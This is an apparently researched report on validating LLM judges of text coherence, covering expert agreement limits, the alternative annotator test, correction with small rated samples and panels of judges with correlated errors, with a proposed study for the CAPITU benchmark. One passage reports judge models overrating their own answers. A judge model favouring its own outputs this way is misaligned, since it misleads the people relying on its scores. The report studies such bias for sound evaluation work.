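If three experts' ratings correlate at 0.4 with each other, the maximum correlation between a judge's ratings and the experts' average is 0.82. A correlation of 0.6 is almost three quarters of that maximum, though it would look mediocre against a maximum of 1.

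For SummEval, Krippendorff's alpha can serve as a rough substitute for r. The experts' first-round alpha of 0.41 gives a limit of 0.82. Their second-round alpha of 0.71 gives 0.94, but it was probably inflated because the experts had seen each other's scores. The true limit is probably between the two. Both alphas cover all four qualities, and the limit for coherence alone is probably lower.

Experts in other fields disagree a great deal too. Nagl and colleagues cite a German study in which 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' law exams on a scale of 0 to 18. The highest and lowest marks for an exam were 6.47 points apart on average, and only 42 percent of the marks were within one point of the exam's mean. Researchers would have learned little about a language model judge by comparing it with just one of those graders.

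The formula assumes that the raters' errors are independent. If all the experts favor connectives like "therefore", they will agree more and the limit will rise, and a judge that shares this preference will score well because of it rather than because it measures coherence. A low limit also doesn't make a low correlation acceptable. When experts correlate with each other at only 0.2, the rubric may be too vague, and the team should fix it before testing any judge.

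### Statistics that mislead near the ceiling

If a judge gives every text a 5, its correlation with the experts is undefined, and software typically returns a blank. A team that calculates one correlation per system and then averages them might skip the blanks, leaving out the systems on which the judge failed to tell any texts apart.

When a model gives nearly every text the same score, its correlation with expert ratings depends on the few texts it scores differently. Suppose experts rate 100 answers with an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.8, while the model gives 97 of them a 5 and the other three a 4. If the experts gave those three answers a 2, the correlation is 0.44. If they gave two of them a 2 and one a 5, it is about 0.22. If they gave all three a 4, it is zero.

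Counting matches has the opposite fault, because it flatters a lenient judge. Here experts call 90 of 100 texts coherent and the judge calls 98 coherent:

| | Experts: coherent | Experts: incoherent |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: coherent | 90 | 8 |
| Judge: incoherent | 0 | 2 |

Suppose experts label 90 of 100 texts coherent, a model labels 98 coherent, and they agree on 92. A judge that always answered "coherent" would agree with the experts on 90. By chance, the experts and the model would both say "coherent" 88.2 percent of the time (0.90 × 0.98) and "incoherent" 0.2 percent of the time (0.10 × 0.02). Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore (0.92 − 0.884) / (1 − 0.884), or about 0.31. The gap was smaller in a medical study that Li and colleagues cite, where raw agreement was 0.80 and kappa was 0.59.

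This judge caught two of the ten incoherent texts. With only ten such texts, its true catch rate could be from about 6 to 51 percent. If it had caught 10 out of 50, the range would narrow to about 11 to 33 percent. This is another reason to include several dozen weak or damaged texts, however rare they are in the benchmark.

### Single texts and system averages

A judge can be poor at scoring single texts but good at ranking systems, because random errors largely cancel out in an average. Suppose experts and a judge score 200 texts from each of 18 systems. The systems' true averages have a standard deviation of 0.2, the texts within each system have one of 0.6, and the judge adds a random error of 1.2 to each text. The table also shows what happens if the judge is more lenient towards some systems than others, with a standard deviation of 0.2:

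| Judge's errors | Correlation for single texts | Correlation for system averages |
|---|---|---|
| Random only | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| Random, plus unequal leniency | 0.46 | 0.69 |

If the judge overrates some systems' texts more than others, its correlation with expert ratings on single texts hardly changes, but the error seriously distorts the ranking of systems, because scoring more texts doesn't average it out. A benchmark that ranks systems therefore needs expert-rated texts from every system, to compare the judge's average error across systems.

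The system-level correlation also needs caution because it rests on only 18 systems. With so few, a correlation of 0.69 is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.9. A couple of very weak systems can raise it even if the judge can't rank the good ones. Fabbri and colleagues cite earlier work showing that automatic metrics agreed with each other on summaries of the quality common in older test collections, but disagreed widely on the better summaries of newer systems. If the purpose is to compare leading models, the team should repeat the calculation for those models alone.

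### The alternative annotator test

The alternative annotator test checks whether a language model judge represents a group of raters about as well as one of the group's members does. A correlation with human ratings, however high, is not enough by itself to show that the judge can replace a person.

The test leaves out one expert at a time. For each text, it measures how far the judge's score and the excluded expert's score each are from the remaining experts' scores. Suppose three experts give a text 5, 4 and 3, and the judge gives it a 4. When the test leaves out the expert who gave the 5, the judge's distance from the other two (the root mean squared difference) is 0.71 and the excluded expert's is 1.58, so that text counts in the judge's favor.

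Over all the texts, the program compares how often the judge was closer with how often the excluded expert was. The judge can succeed even if the expert was closer more often, because it gets an allowance for costing much less than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. With an allowance of 0.2, the judge can still succeed against an expert who is closer on 40 percent of texts when the judge is closer on only 25 percent and the rest are tied. A significance test checks that the expert's lead is below the allowance, with a correction because the program repeats the comparison for every expert. The winning rate is the share of experts against whom the judge succeeds, and the judge passes overall if this is at least 0.5.

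Calderon and colleagues ran the test on all 1,600 SummEval summaries, using the three experts' ratings and an allowance of 0.2. These are the results for coherence:

| Judge | Average Pearson correlation | Winning rate | At least as close as the excluded expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.47 | 1.00 | 75% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | 1.00 | 75% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.40 | 0.67 | 66% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.38 | 0.67 | 64% |
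| Llama 3.1 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 70% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.17 | 0.33 | 58% |

Five of the six judges passed, although none had a correlation as high as 0.5. This is partly because of the allowance and the large number of summaries, and partly because the test depends on how close a judge's scores are to the experts' scores, while a correlation depends on whether the judge puts the texts in the right order. A judge that scores near the middle of the scale is seldom far from any expert's score. GPT-4o-mini gave 79 percent of the summaries a 3 or a 4 and almost none a 5, although the experts gave a quarter of them a 5. It passed the test but was no use for identifying the most coherent summaries. The same model gave nearly full marks on average in CAPITU, so how a judge uses the scale depends heavily on the task.

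This test can give badly misleading results when most scores are at the top of the scale. SummEval's experts gave 89 percent of the summaries a 5 for factual consistency, and Mistral 7B gave a 5 to 97 percent. Mistral's correlation with the experts was only 0.10, but its winning rate was 1.00. GPT-4o's correlation was 0.62, but its winning rate was zero because it gave a 4 to many summaries that the experts gave a 5. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a judge that always answered 5 would pass the test on this data.

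One remedy for skewed ratings is to weight each text by how rare its rating is, so that each score on the scale counts equally. A judge that always gave a 5 would then do well on only one of the scores. This weighting makes the result less precise, since much of it now depends on a few texts with rare ratings. With consistency ratings distributed like SummEval's, 1,600 summaries would carry about as much information as 220 equally weighted ones.

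The verdict also depends on the allowance. On most of the study's ten datasets, the judges failed with an allowance below 0.05 and passed with one above 0.3, so a team should choose and justify its allowance before seeing any results. Weak raters also make the test easier to pass, which is why Calderon and colleagues want every study to report how well its raters agreed. They find that 50 to 100 texts are usually enough. A pass may also hold for only one kind of text. In Nagl and colleagues' legal study, judges from two providers passed the test on solutions written by people, which doesn't show how they would do on solutions written by models.

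### Texts with more than one reasonable rating

Sometimes an expert thinks that both 4 and 5 would be fair scores, but most studies force the expert to choose one. The ratings then look the same whether every expert would accept either score and picks one at random, or half the experts believe that only a 4 is right and the other half that only a 5 is. The experts disagree only in the second case.

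Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, prove that making people choose one option can't reveal every rating they would accept, unless the scale has a separate option for each combination of acceptable ratings. This affects which judge model a team selects, because people and models may choose differently when more than one rating seems acceptable. A cautious expert might choose 4 and a generous judge model 5, even if both would rate either score acceptable.

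Guerdan and colleagues compared eight commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks, none of which was described as a test of coherence. Judges selected using forced-choice ratings performed up to 30 percent worse than those selected by asking raters for every acceptable answer. In a task on toxic comments, Mistral Small ranked first when raters could give every acceptable answer but seventh of eight when they had to choose one.

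For coherence, raters could tick every score they consider reasonable, at least on part of the sample. A five-point scale allows 31 combinations, too many to list as options. But raters are probably mostly unsure between neighbouring scores, so half points might be enough if the rubric defines 4.5 as "either 4 or 5 would be fair". The language model has to use the same format.

Accepting several answers makes agreement easier, so a study must state exactly what counts as a match. Li and colleagues report that one medical judge agreed with at least one expert 83 percent of the time, but with the majority only 51 percent. The judge comes from *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text* (Chen, Wen and Zulkernine, 2025). Both figures compare the same verdicts with different references.

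If, for example, experts gave yes-or-no verdicts and split on 60 percent of the texts, any answer to those texts would meet the looser standard because it would match at least one expert. A judge that tossed a coin would then reach 80 percent agreement, by matching an expert on all of the split texts and half of the others. Guerdan's method is stricter because it counts a rating as acceptable only to the extent that individual experts would accept it.

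### Correcting the judge with a small rated sample

Expert ratings of a few texts can also correct the judge's average over many. A family of methods called prediction-powered inference does this. In its simplest form:

Corrected average = judge's average on all texts + average of (expert rating − judge's score) on the rated texts

Suppose a judge gives 200 answers an average score of 97 out of 100. On a random 50 of them, the experts' average is 86 and the judge's is 96. Subtracting the 10-point difference gives a corrected average of 87 for all 200. This removes the judge's general leniency, but it doesn't correct errors in the scores of individual texts. If leniency differs between systems, experts need to rate a separate sample from each one.

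How much expert time the judge saves depends on how closely its scores correlate with the experts' ratings. Even with the best weight on the judge's scores, the share of ratings saved is at most the square of the correlation, or 25 percent at a correlation of 0.5 and 9 percent at 0.3. A judge that gave every answer the same score would save nothing, because the estimate would just be the experts' average.

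Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The theorem is about accuracy, so it applies to coherence most directly when the judge gives yes-or-no verdicts. The result is discouraging for benchmarks that use a small, older model to judge the newest models.

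Teams can also choose more carefully which texts people rate. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) first measures how well the judge agrees with several other language models on the full set of texts. It then draws 20 random subsets and keeps the one where this agreement is closest to that of the full set. People rate only that subset. In tests on 15 datasets, including data from SummEval, the method's estimates of agreement between the judge and people had 18.7 percent less error on average than those from random selection. It needed 32.5 percent fewer ratings for the same accuracy.

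The method assumes that if a subset is representative of how much models agree with each other, it is also representative of how much the judge agrees with people. That could fail for coherence if all the models overlook the same faults or give nearly everything full marks. Unell and colleagues also found that the method had a smaller advantage in determining whether a judge's reliability is above a set threshold, where it beat random selection 65 percent of the time. A random sample is easier to defend if the study can afford the ratings.

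A few rated texts can go into the judge's prompt as examples instead. When Calderon and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini four examples, its average winning rate on samples of 100 SummEval ratings, covering all four qualities, rose from 0 to 0.77. For coherence, however, the judge went from giving too few summaries a 4 or 5 to giving too many. Its share of these scores rose from 33 to 61 percent, compared with the experts' 45 percent. After any change of this kind, the judge needs a new test on texts that weren't used as examples.

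### A study for CAPITU

Bonás and colleagues worry that their judge may miss subtle differences in quality. To test this, they could collect all 18 models' existing answers to ten prompts from each of the three difficulty levels, for a total of 540 texts. They could add the 60 lowest-scoring answers to other prompts and 60 damaged copies of good answers, some with one sentence out of place and others with several. Three raters scoring all 660 texts would give 1,980 ratings. At two minutes per rating, that would take 66 hours, or 22 hours per rater.

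Brazilian teachers of Portuguese or experienced editors would be suitable raters. They should see the same prompt, answer and facts about the book as the judge did. The original rubric doesn't define coherence, so the team would do better to write a definition and have the judge score the texts again using it. The definition should cover all the genres in the benchmark, since a letter inviting a reading club to discuss a novel is organized differently from a critical analysis. The team also has to state whether constraints excuse awkward writing, since one rater may forgive a telegraphic style because the prompt limited repeated words, while another may not. Testing the published scores as well would require a separate set of ratings under the original instructions.

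The most informative texts are those the judge gave nearly full marks. If the experts also give almost all of them a 5, the high scores are deserved and CAPITU needs harder tasks to separate the models. If the experts give them a range of ratings and agree about which are better, the judge is missing real differences. If the experts' ratings vary but they don't agree about which texts are better, the differences may be too subjective to measure, or the rubric may be too vague. The damaged copies would help to tell these two explanations apart, because experts who agree on how to rate copies with moved sentences can at least apply the rubric to clear faults.

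The team should decide in advance what counts as success. For example, the team might require the judge to lower its score for at least 80 percent of the damaged copies that the experts mark down by a full point. The team should also compare the judge's average error for each of the 18 models, because scoring some models more leniently than others would directly affect the ranking.

Even a successful study of this size couldn't confirm the order of the top models. GPT-5's lead of 1.4 percentage points over GPT-5.2 with reasoning equals 0.056 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Suppose the difference between the two models' ratings on the same prompt has a standard deviation of 0.8. With 30 shared prompts, the experts could only establish a gap of at least about 0.3. With all 200, the gap would still have to be at least about 0.11. Establishing a gap of 0.056 would take roughly 800 prompts.

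The study could also test the claim that constraints don't harm quality. Six of the models could answer the same 30 tasks again without constraints, and the raters could score these 180 answers mixed in with the rest. This would add only 18 hours of rating and provide the comparison between constrained and unconstrained answers that CAPITU now lacks.

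## Can a panel of LLM judges replace the human check?

Expert ratings are slow and expensive, so a team may prefer to average the scores that several language models give each text. Such a panel can reduce some errors, but it helps less the more often its models make the same mistakes.

### The case for a panel

If one judge scores a text half a point too high and another half a point too low, their average is right. When k judges make independent errors of similar size, averaging their scores divides the typical error by √k, so nine judges would cut it to a third. Likewise, if nine independent judges are each right 70 percent of the time, their majority vote is right 90 percent of the time.

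The best-known evidence for panels comes from Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. Their panel, PoLL, had three small models from different companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. The judges decided whether answers to factual questions contained the correct answer, and the majority verdict counted. These are the Cohen's kappas with human verdicts on three sets of questions:

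| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Best member of the panel | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Panel | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three datasets and cost seven to eight times less. But it was only slightly better than its best member on two datasets, and slightly worse on HotpotQA. GPT-4's poor result on Natural Questions was partly due to the prompt, since telling it not to overthink raised its kappa from 0.627 to 0.725.

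In another test, Verga and colleagues ranked chatbots by the judges' scores and compared the results with a ranking based on public votes. The Kendall correlation was 0.778 for the panel and 0.667 for GPT-4. The published values imply that there were only nine chatbots, so the panel put 32 of the 36 pairs in the same order as the public votes, and GPT-4 put 30.

A more useful advantage is that a panel reduces the effect of any one judge's favouritism. On one set of harder questions, each judge overrated its own answers more than the other judges overrated them. The panel's errors also varied less from model to model than any single judge's did. This matters for CAPITU because its only judge, GPT-4o-mini, and the model it rated most coherent are both from OpenAI. Adding judges from other companies would reduce the effect of any bias towards OpenAI's models, but not the effect of a preference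 for familiar wording that all the judges share.

A panel of LLM judges at Amazon seems to have outperformed each of its members. Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *SynthAVE*, used 21 judges, seven models with three prompts each, to check labels for 12,726 products, such as whether a listing supports the claim that a laptop stand is silver. The majority vote agreed with the final labels 95.0 percent of the time, and no single judge did better. Varying the model helped more than varying the prompt. With three judges, three different models gave 91.8 percent agreement, while one model with three prompts gave 89.9 percent.

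However, the comparison probably favours the panel. Experts decided a label only when the panel disagreed with the original one, which happened for 1,416 products. For the other 11,310, Scarinci and colleagues accepted the panel's label, so a single judge that disagreed with it would presumably count as wrong. The panel was right on 786 (56 percent) of the disputed labels, which were no doubt harder than average. An expert also checked 400 of the accepted labels and overturned 12. If errors were as common among all the accepted labels, the panel's overall accuracy would still be high, at about 93 percent.

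### When judges agree about coherence

*ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) steered models towards several traits at once and had GPT-4o-mini score the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then rescored all of one model's answers. The two judges' scores correlated at 0.860 for coherence and 0.775 for the traits, and ranked the steering methods in nearly the same order.

This is encouraging for GPT-4o-mini, but a few very bad answers can produce a high correlation. Suppose two judges score 99 good answers around 92, with a standard deviation of 3 and no relation between their scores. If both then give a 10 to one gibberish answer, the correlation over all 100 answers is 0.88. Steering can produce gibberish. An older method that Ghasemi and colleagues tested lowered average coherence from 93.2 to 28.5 at its default strength. They tuned the methods to avoid such collapses in their main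 comparison, but the correlation of 0.860 still doesn't show how well the judges agreed about the good answers. The prompt also defines coherence broadly, as grammar, consistency and responsiveness to the question.

Agreement was weaker in *An Information-Geometric Justification for Composite Coherence in Event-Based Narrative Extraction* (Keith-Norambuena, 2026), where GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored from 1 to 100 how coherent a story each sequence of documents told. On news articles about Cuba, the Spearman correlations between the judges were about 0.6. On research papers about data visualization, they were only 0.23 to 0.49, and the average score was about 55 from GPT-5.4 but 20 from Claude. Averaging the two gives about 38, which is far from either judge's average. The combined score could still be useful for comparing sequences, but it can't show whether they are coherent in absolute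 terms.

Some papers describe a panel as validated without having compared it with readers. *Agenda-based Narrative Extraction* calls its pair of judges a validated proxy for human evaluation of coherence. But its protocol comes from *LLM-as-a-Judge Approaches as Proxies for Mathematical Coherence in Narrative Extraction* (Keith, 2025), which tested judges against a mathematical measure of coherence. Anyone who reuses such a panel should check what it was compared with.

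### The effective number of judges

Averaging can't cancel a mistake that every judge makes. If r is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, a panel of k judges reduces random error only as much as this number of independent judges would:

Effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The formula follows from the variance of an average. If each judge's errors have variance σ², the error of the panel's average has variance σ²(1 + (k − 1)r)/k. For n independent judges it would be σ²/n, and setting the two equal gives the effective number, n. This number falls from k when r is 0 to 1 when r is 1. As a panel grows, it approaches 1/r, so if r is 0.4, even a thousand judges are equivalent to fewer than 2.5 independent ones.

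Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families. In the main experiment, the judges decided whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and the most common label counted as correct. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, which gives

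9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Kohli repeated the test on three other sets of questions and compared each panel with its best member. The last column shows how accurate the panel would have been if the judges had made the same kinds of errors independently:

| Task | Effective number | Panel | Best single judge | Panel, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one statement follow from another? (MNLI) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
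| The same question, other texts (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Which explanation is likelier? (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Which answer is better? (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. When all nine gave the same label, it was wrong 9.1 percent of the time. Choosing models from different companies didn't prevent shared errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most similar errors of any pair, with a correlation of 0.603. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges.

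A panel can still be useful to a team without correct labels, which can't know which judge is best. The panel's accuracy on MNLI was 4.5 percentage points above the average for its members. Kohli also took a third of the items from those on which people disagreed most, so some of the judges' "errors" may be reasonable readings. But shuffling each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty reduced the correlation between judges' errors to 0.060, so shared difficulty explains little of it.

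Larger panels add little. Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested 32 judges on the same kinds of task in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* and found an effective number of only 1.97 to 2.23. The result depends on what the panel is supposed to reproduce. Measured by how closely their mix of labels matched the mix that people gave, the 32 judges were worth 2.3 to 3.75 people. The researchers estimate that adding similar judges without limit would raise that to 4.0 at most.

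### Strong judges, weak judges and repeated votes

Better models don't necessarily make more independent mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested panels on pairs of answers for which the better one was known. The correlations and effective numbers in the table are for RewardBench:

| Panel | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority right, RewardBench | Majority right, PKU-SafeRLHF |
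|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% | 68.0% |
| The same three and three Gemini models | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% | 67.3% |
| The same six and five small open-weight models | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% | 71.3% |

GPT-5.6, Claude and Grok come from different companies, yet they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adding the small models doubled the six-judge panel's effective number of independent judges and made its verdicts more accurate on both datasets. But the panel of three was still the most accurate on RewardBench.

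A high effective number is therefore not enough, because it measures how independent the judges' errors are, not how rare they are. Suppose a team expands the panel of GPT-5.6, Claude and Grok with three judges that score by coin toss. The new judges add no information about coherence, but only three of the 15 pairs of judges now have correlated errors, so the average correlation falls to 0.112 and the effective number rises from 1.41 to 3.85.

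Correlated errors can also make a difference between two systems look more certain than it is. Ten judges comparing 100 pairs of answers produce 1,000 votes, but on only 100 pairs. In up to 28 percent of the comparisons that Hossain and colleagues simulated, the difference was significant when every vote was treated as independent but not when the test was based on the pairs. Similarly, if nine judges scored a model's 200 answers in CAPITU, the standard error should be based on the 200 answers, not the 1,800 scores.

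Repeated votes from one model are even less independent. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, formed juries from repeated votes by the same model. Error correlations were 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3 models and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax models. At a correlation of 0.95, five votes are equivalent to 1.04 independent votes. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3 percent of the time with one vote, 47.5 percent with three and 48.2 percent with five. These accuracy figures are weaker evidence than the correlations, because guessing would have been right half the time and independent votes would have lowered the model's accuracy. Juries of different models also fell short of what independent voting would achieve.

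This doesn't contradict the finding by Stureborg and colleagues that averaging ten GPT-4 scores improved agreement with experts. Averaging reduces random variation, but not a fault that occurs in every run.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) uses texts closer to those in coherence studies. It compares three LLM judges and Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing any text. On all seven datasets with graded criteria, the judges agreed with each other more than with human labels. For learner essays, the average weighted kappa was 0.38 between judges and 0.18 between judges and people. For chatbot replies, the averages were 0.66 and 0.31. When Jev was confident and wrong, the LLM judges gave the same answer 96.0 percent of the time, compared with the 50.3 percent expected if their errors were independent.

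Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge that noise in the human labels could explain some of the difference in agreement. The judges were also harsher than people on six of the seven datasets, perhaps because the human raters followed conventions that the rubrics left out. But the shared errors limited the benefit of sending Jev's uncertain cases to an LLM judge. Doing so improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even when the researchers used the correct answers to decide which cases to send.

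### Panels that rated coherence

None of these experiments on shared errors reports a result for coherence alone, so the correlation could be lower or higher for coherence. No published study appears to have tested whether a panel's coherence scores match trusted human ratings better than its best member's scores do, though a few have run similar tests.

In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), 17 open-weight models rated all 1,600 SummEval summaries for coherence and the other three qualities. The paper's statistical model separates a summary's quality from the rater's severity, which would help detect leniency. But its main human standard combines the ratings of SummEval's three experts with those of the five crowd workers, whose average scores were almost unrelated to the experts'. A panel could therefore match the combined ratings without matching the experts.

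In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), five models scored summaries written by people and by the models themselves. Their scores broadly supported the human evaluation, which favoured the human summaries, but shifted partly towards the models' summaries on coherence and conciseness. The models' summaries may well be more coherent, since the study describes them as polished but less informative. But all five judges had also written some of the summaries, so a shared bias towards model-written text is another possible explanation, and agreement among the judges can't rule it out.

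*When Stories Evolve* (2026) checked a panel of LLM judges against human labels on a related question, whether a story contradicts itself. Three judges had to name the earlier fact, the claim that conflicts with it and the missing transition between them. Their majority verdict was 85.7 percent accurate on 120 stories, plus or minus about four points. This is a good result for a panel, but contradiction is only one way for a story to lose coherence. The figure also excludes steps where the judges reached no clear majority.

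### When every judge gives a 5

A panel can restore differences lost to a ceiling only if some of its members give scores below the ceiling. In this invented example, experts rate three texts 5, 4 and 3, and two panels score the same texts:

| Text | Experts | Equally lenient judges | Average | Judges of different strictness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 5.00 | 5, 5, 5 | 5.00 |
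| B | 4 | 5, 5, 5 | 5.00 | 5, 5, 4 | 4.67 |
| C | 3 | 5, 5, 5 | 5.00 | 5, 4, 4 | 4.33 |

Averaging the scores of the equally lenient judges doesn't recover the order of the texts, and adding more of them wouldn't help. The judges of different strictness do recover it, because each one draws the line between a 4 and a 5 in a different place. Someone still has to confirm that the 4s went to the weaker texts, because a judge that gave 4s at random would also spread out the averages.

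The equally lenient judges agree perfectly, but this doesn't show that their scores are valid, because they would agree just as well if all three texts deserved a 5. Only a comparison with the experts' ratings shows that each judge made the same errors of 0, 1 and 2 points. The error correlation is therefore 1, and the three judges provide no more information than one.

Real scores can be almost this uniform. *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) compared two steering methods on each of six models. On one benchmark, all 12 average fluency scores were 4.99 or 5.00, apparently on a five-point scale. A second judge that gave similar scores would agree with the first almost perfectly, but their average wouldn't show which method produced more fluent text.

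Shared leniency can also go unnoticed when the effective number is high. Suppose nine judges all overrate texts by 0.5 on average, and each also makes an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.6. Averaging their scores reduces the standard deviation of the random error to 0.2 but leaves the overrating at 0.5. The correlation between judges' errors doesn't depend on each judge's average error, so the formula still gives an effective number of nine. Researchers therefore have to report the average error too.

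### What a panel must show

A panel can't replace the human check, because a team needs human ratings to find out whether the panel works. Once checked, a panel may still produce better scores than one judge. The team should choose the judges, the prompts and how to combine the scores before the final test. A plain average or majority vote is a sensible starting point. Hossain and colleagues built a program that uses trusted examples to choose between voting rules. On eight datasets about factual accuracy, it chose ordinary majority voting every time.

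The panel should score damaged texts lower than the originals, even when the damage is mild, and should do so more often than its best judge does alone. The panel's average can fall when only one judge detects the fault, so the team should also report how many judges lowered their scores. If no judge lowers its score for a misplaced paragraph, the panel needs a different kind of judge.

The team should then subtract the experts' average rating from each judge's score and report the average error and the correlation between judges' errors. In Kohli's data, the estimate of the effective number of judges stabilized at about 200 items. Coherence may need more care, because errors in the experts' ratings make the judges look more alike than they are. Suppose nine judges make independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.6, and the experts' average has errors with a standard deviation of 0.4.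 Each judge's measured error then includes the experts' error, so the judges' errors appear to have a correlation of 0.31, and the nine judges seem to be worth only 2.6 independent ones. Using several experts per text reduces this problem.

Finally, the panel has to beat its best member on texts that were not used to choose either. Luck usually contributes to the top score on a small sample, whether it belongs to a single judge or a panel picked from many possible combinations. Li and colleagues found that replacing one or two strong judges with weaker but less similar ones raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, a gain small enough to need confirmation on new items.

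For CAPITU, the 660 expert-rated texts proposed earlier would be enough for a first test. The team could use half of the prompts to choose the best judge and the panel, then compare the two on the other half. Nine judges would produce 5,940 scores, with no extra work for the experts. If the panel did no better than its best member, the team could use that judge alone and avoid paying for the other eight.

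A panel can also help a team decide which texts people should read. In the Amazon study's audit, the expert overturned none of the 100 unanimous votes but 12 of the 300 divided ones, so expert time was better spent on divided votes. But coherence scores are near the top of the scale, so most texts would get a unanimous 5, and experts also need to read a random sample of those.
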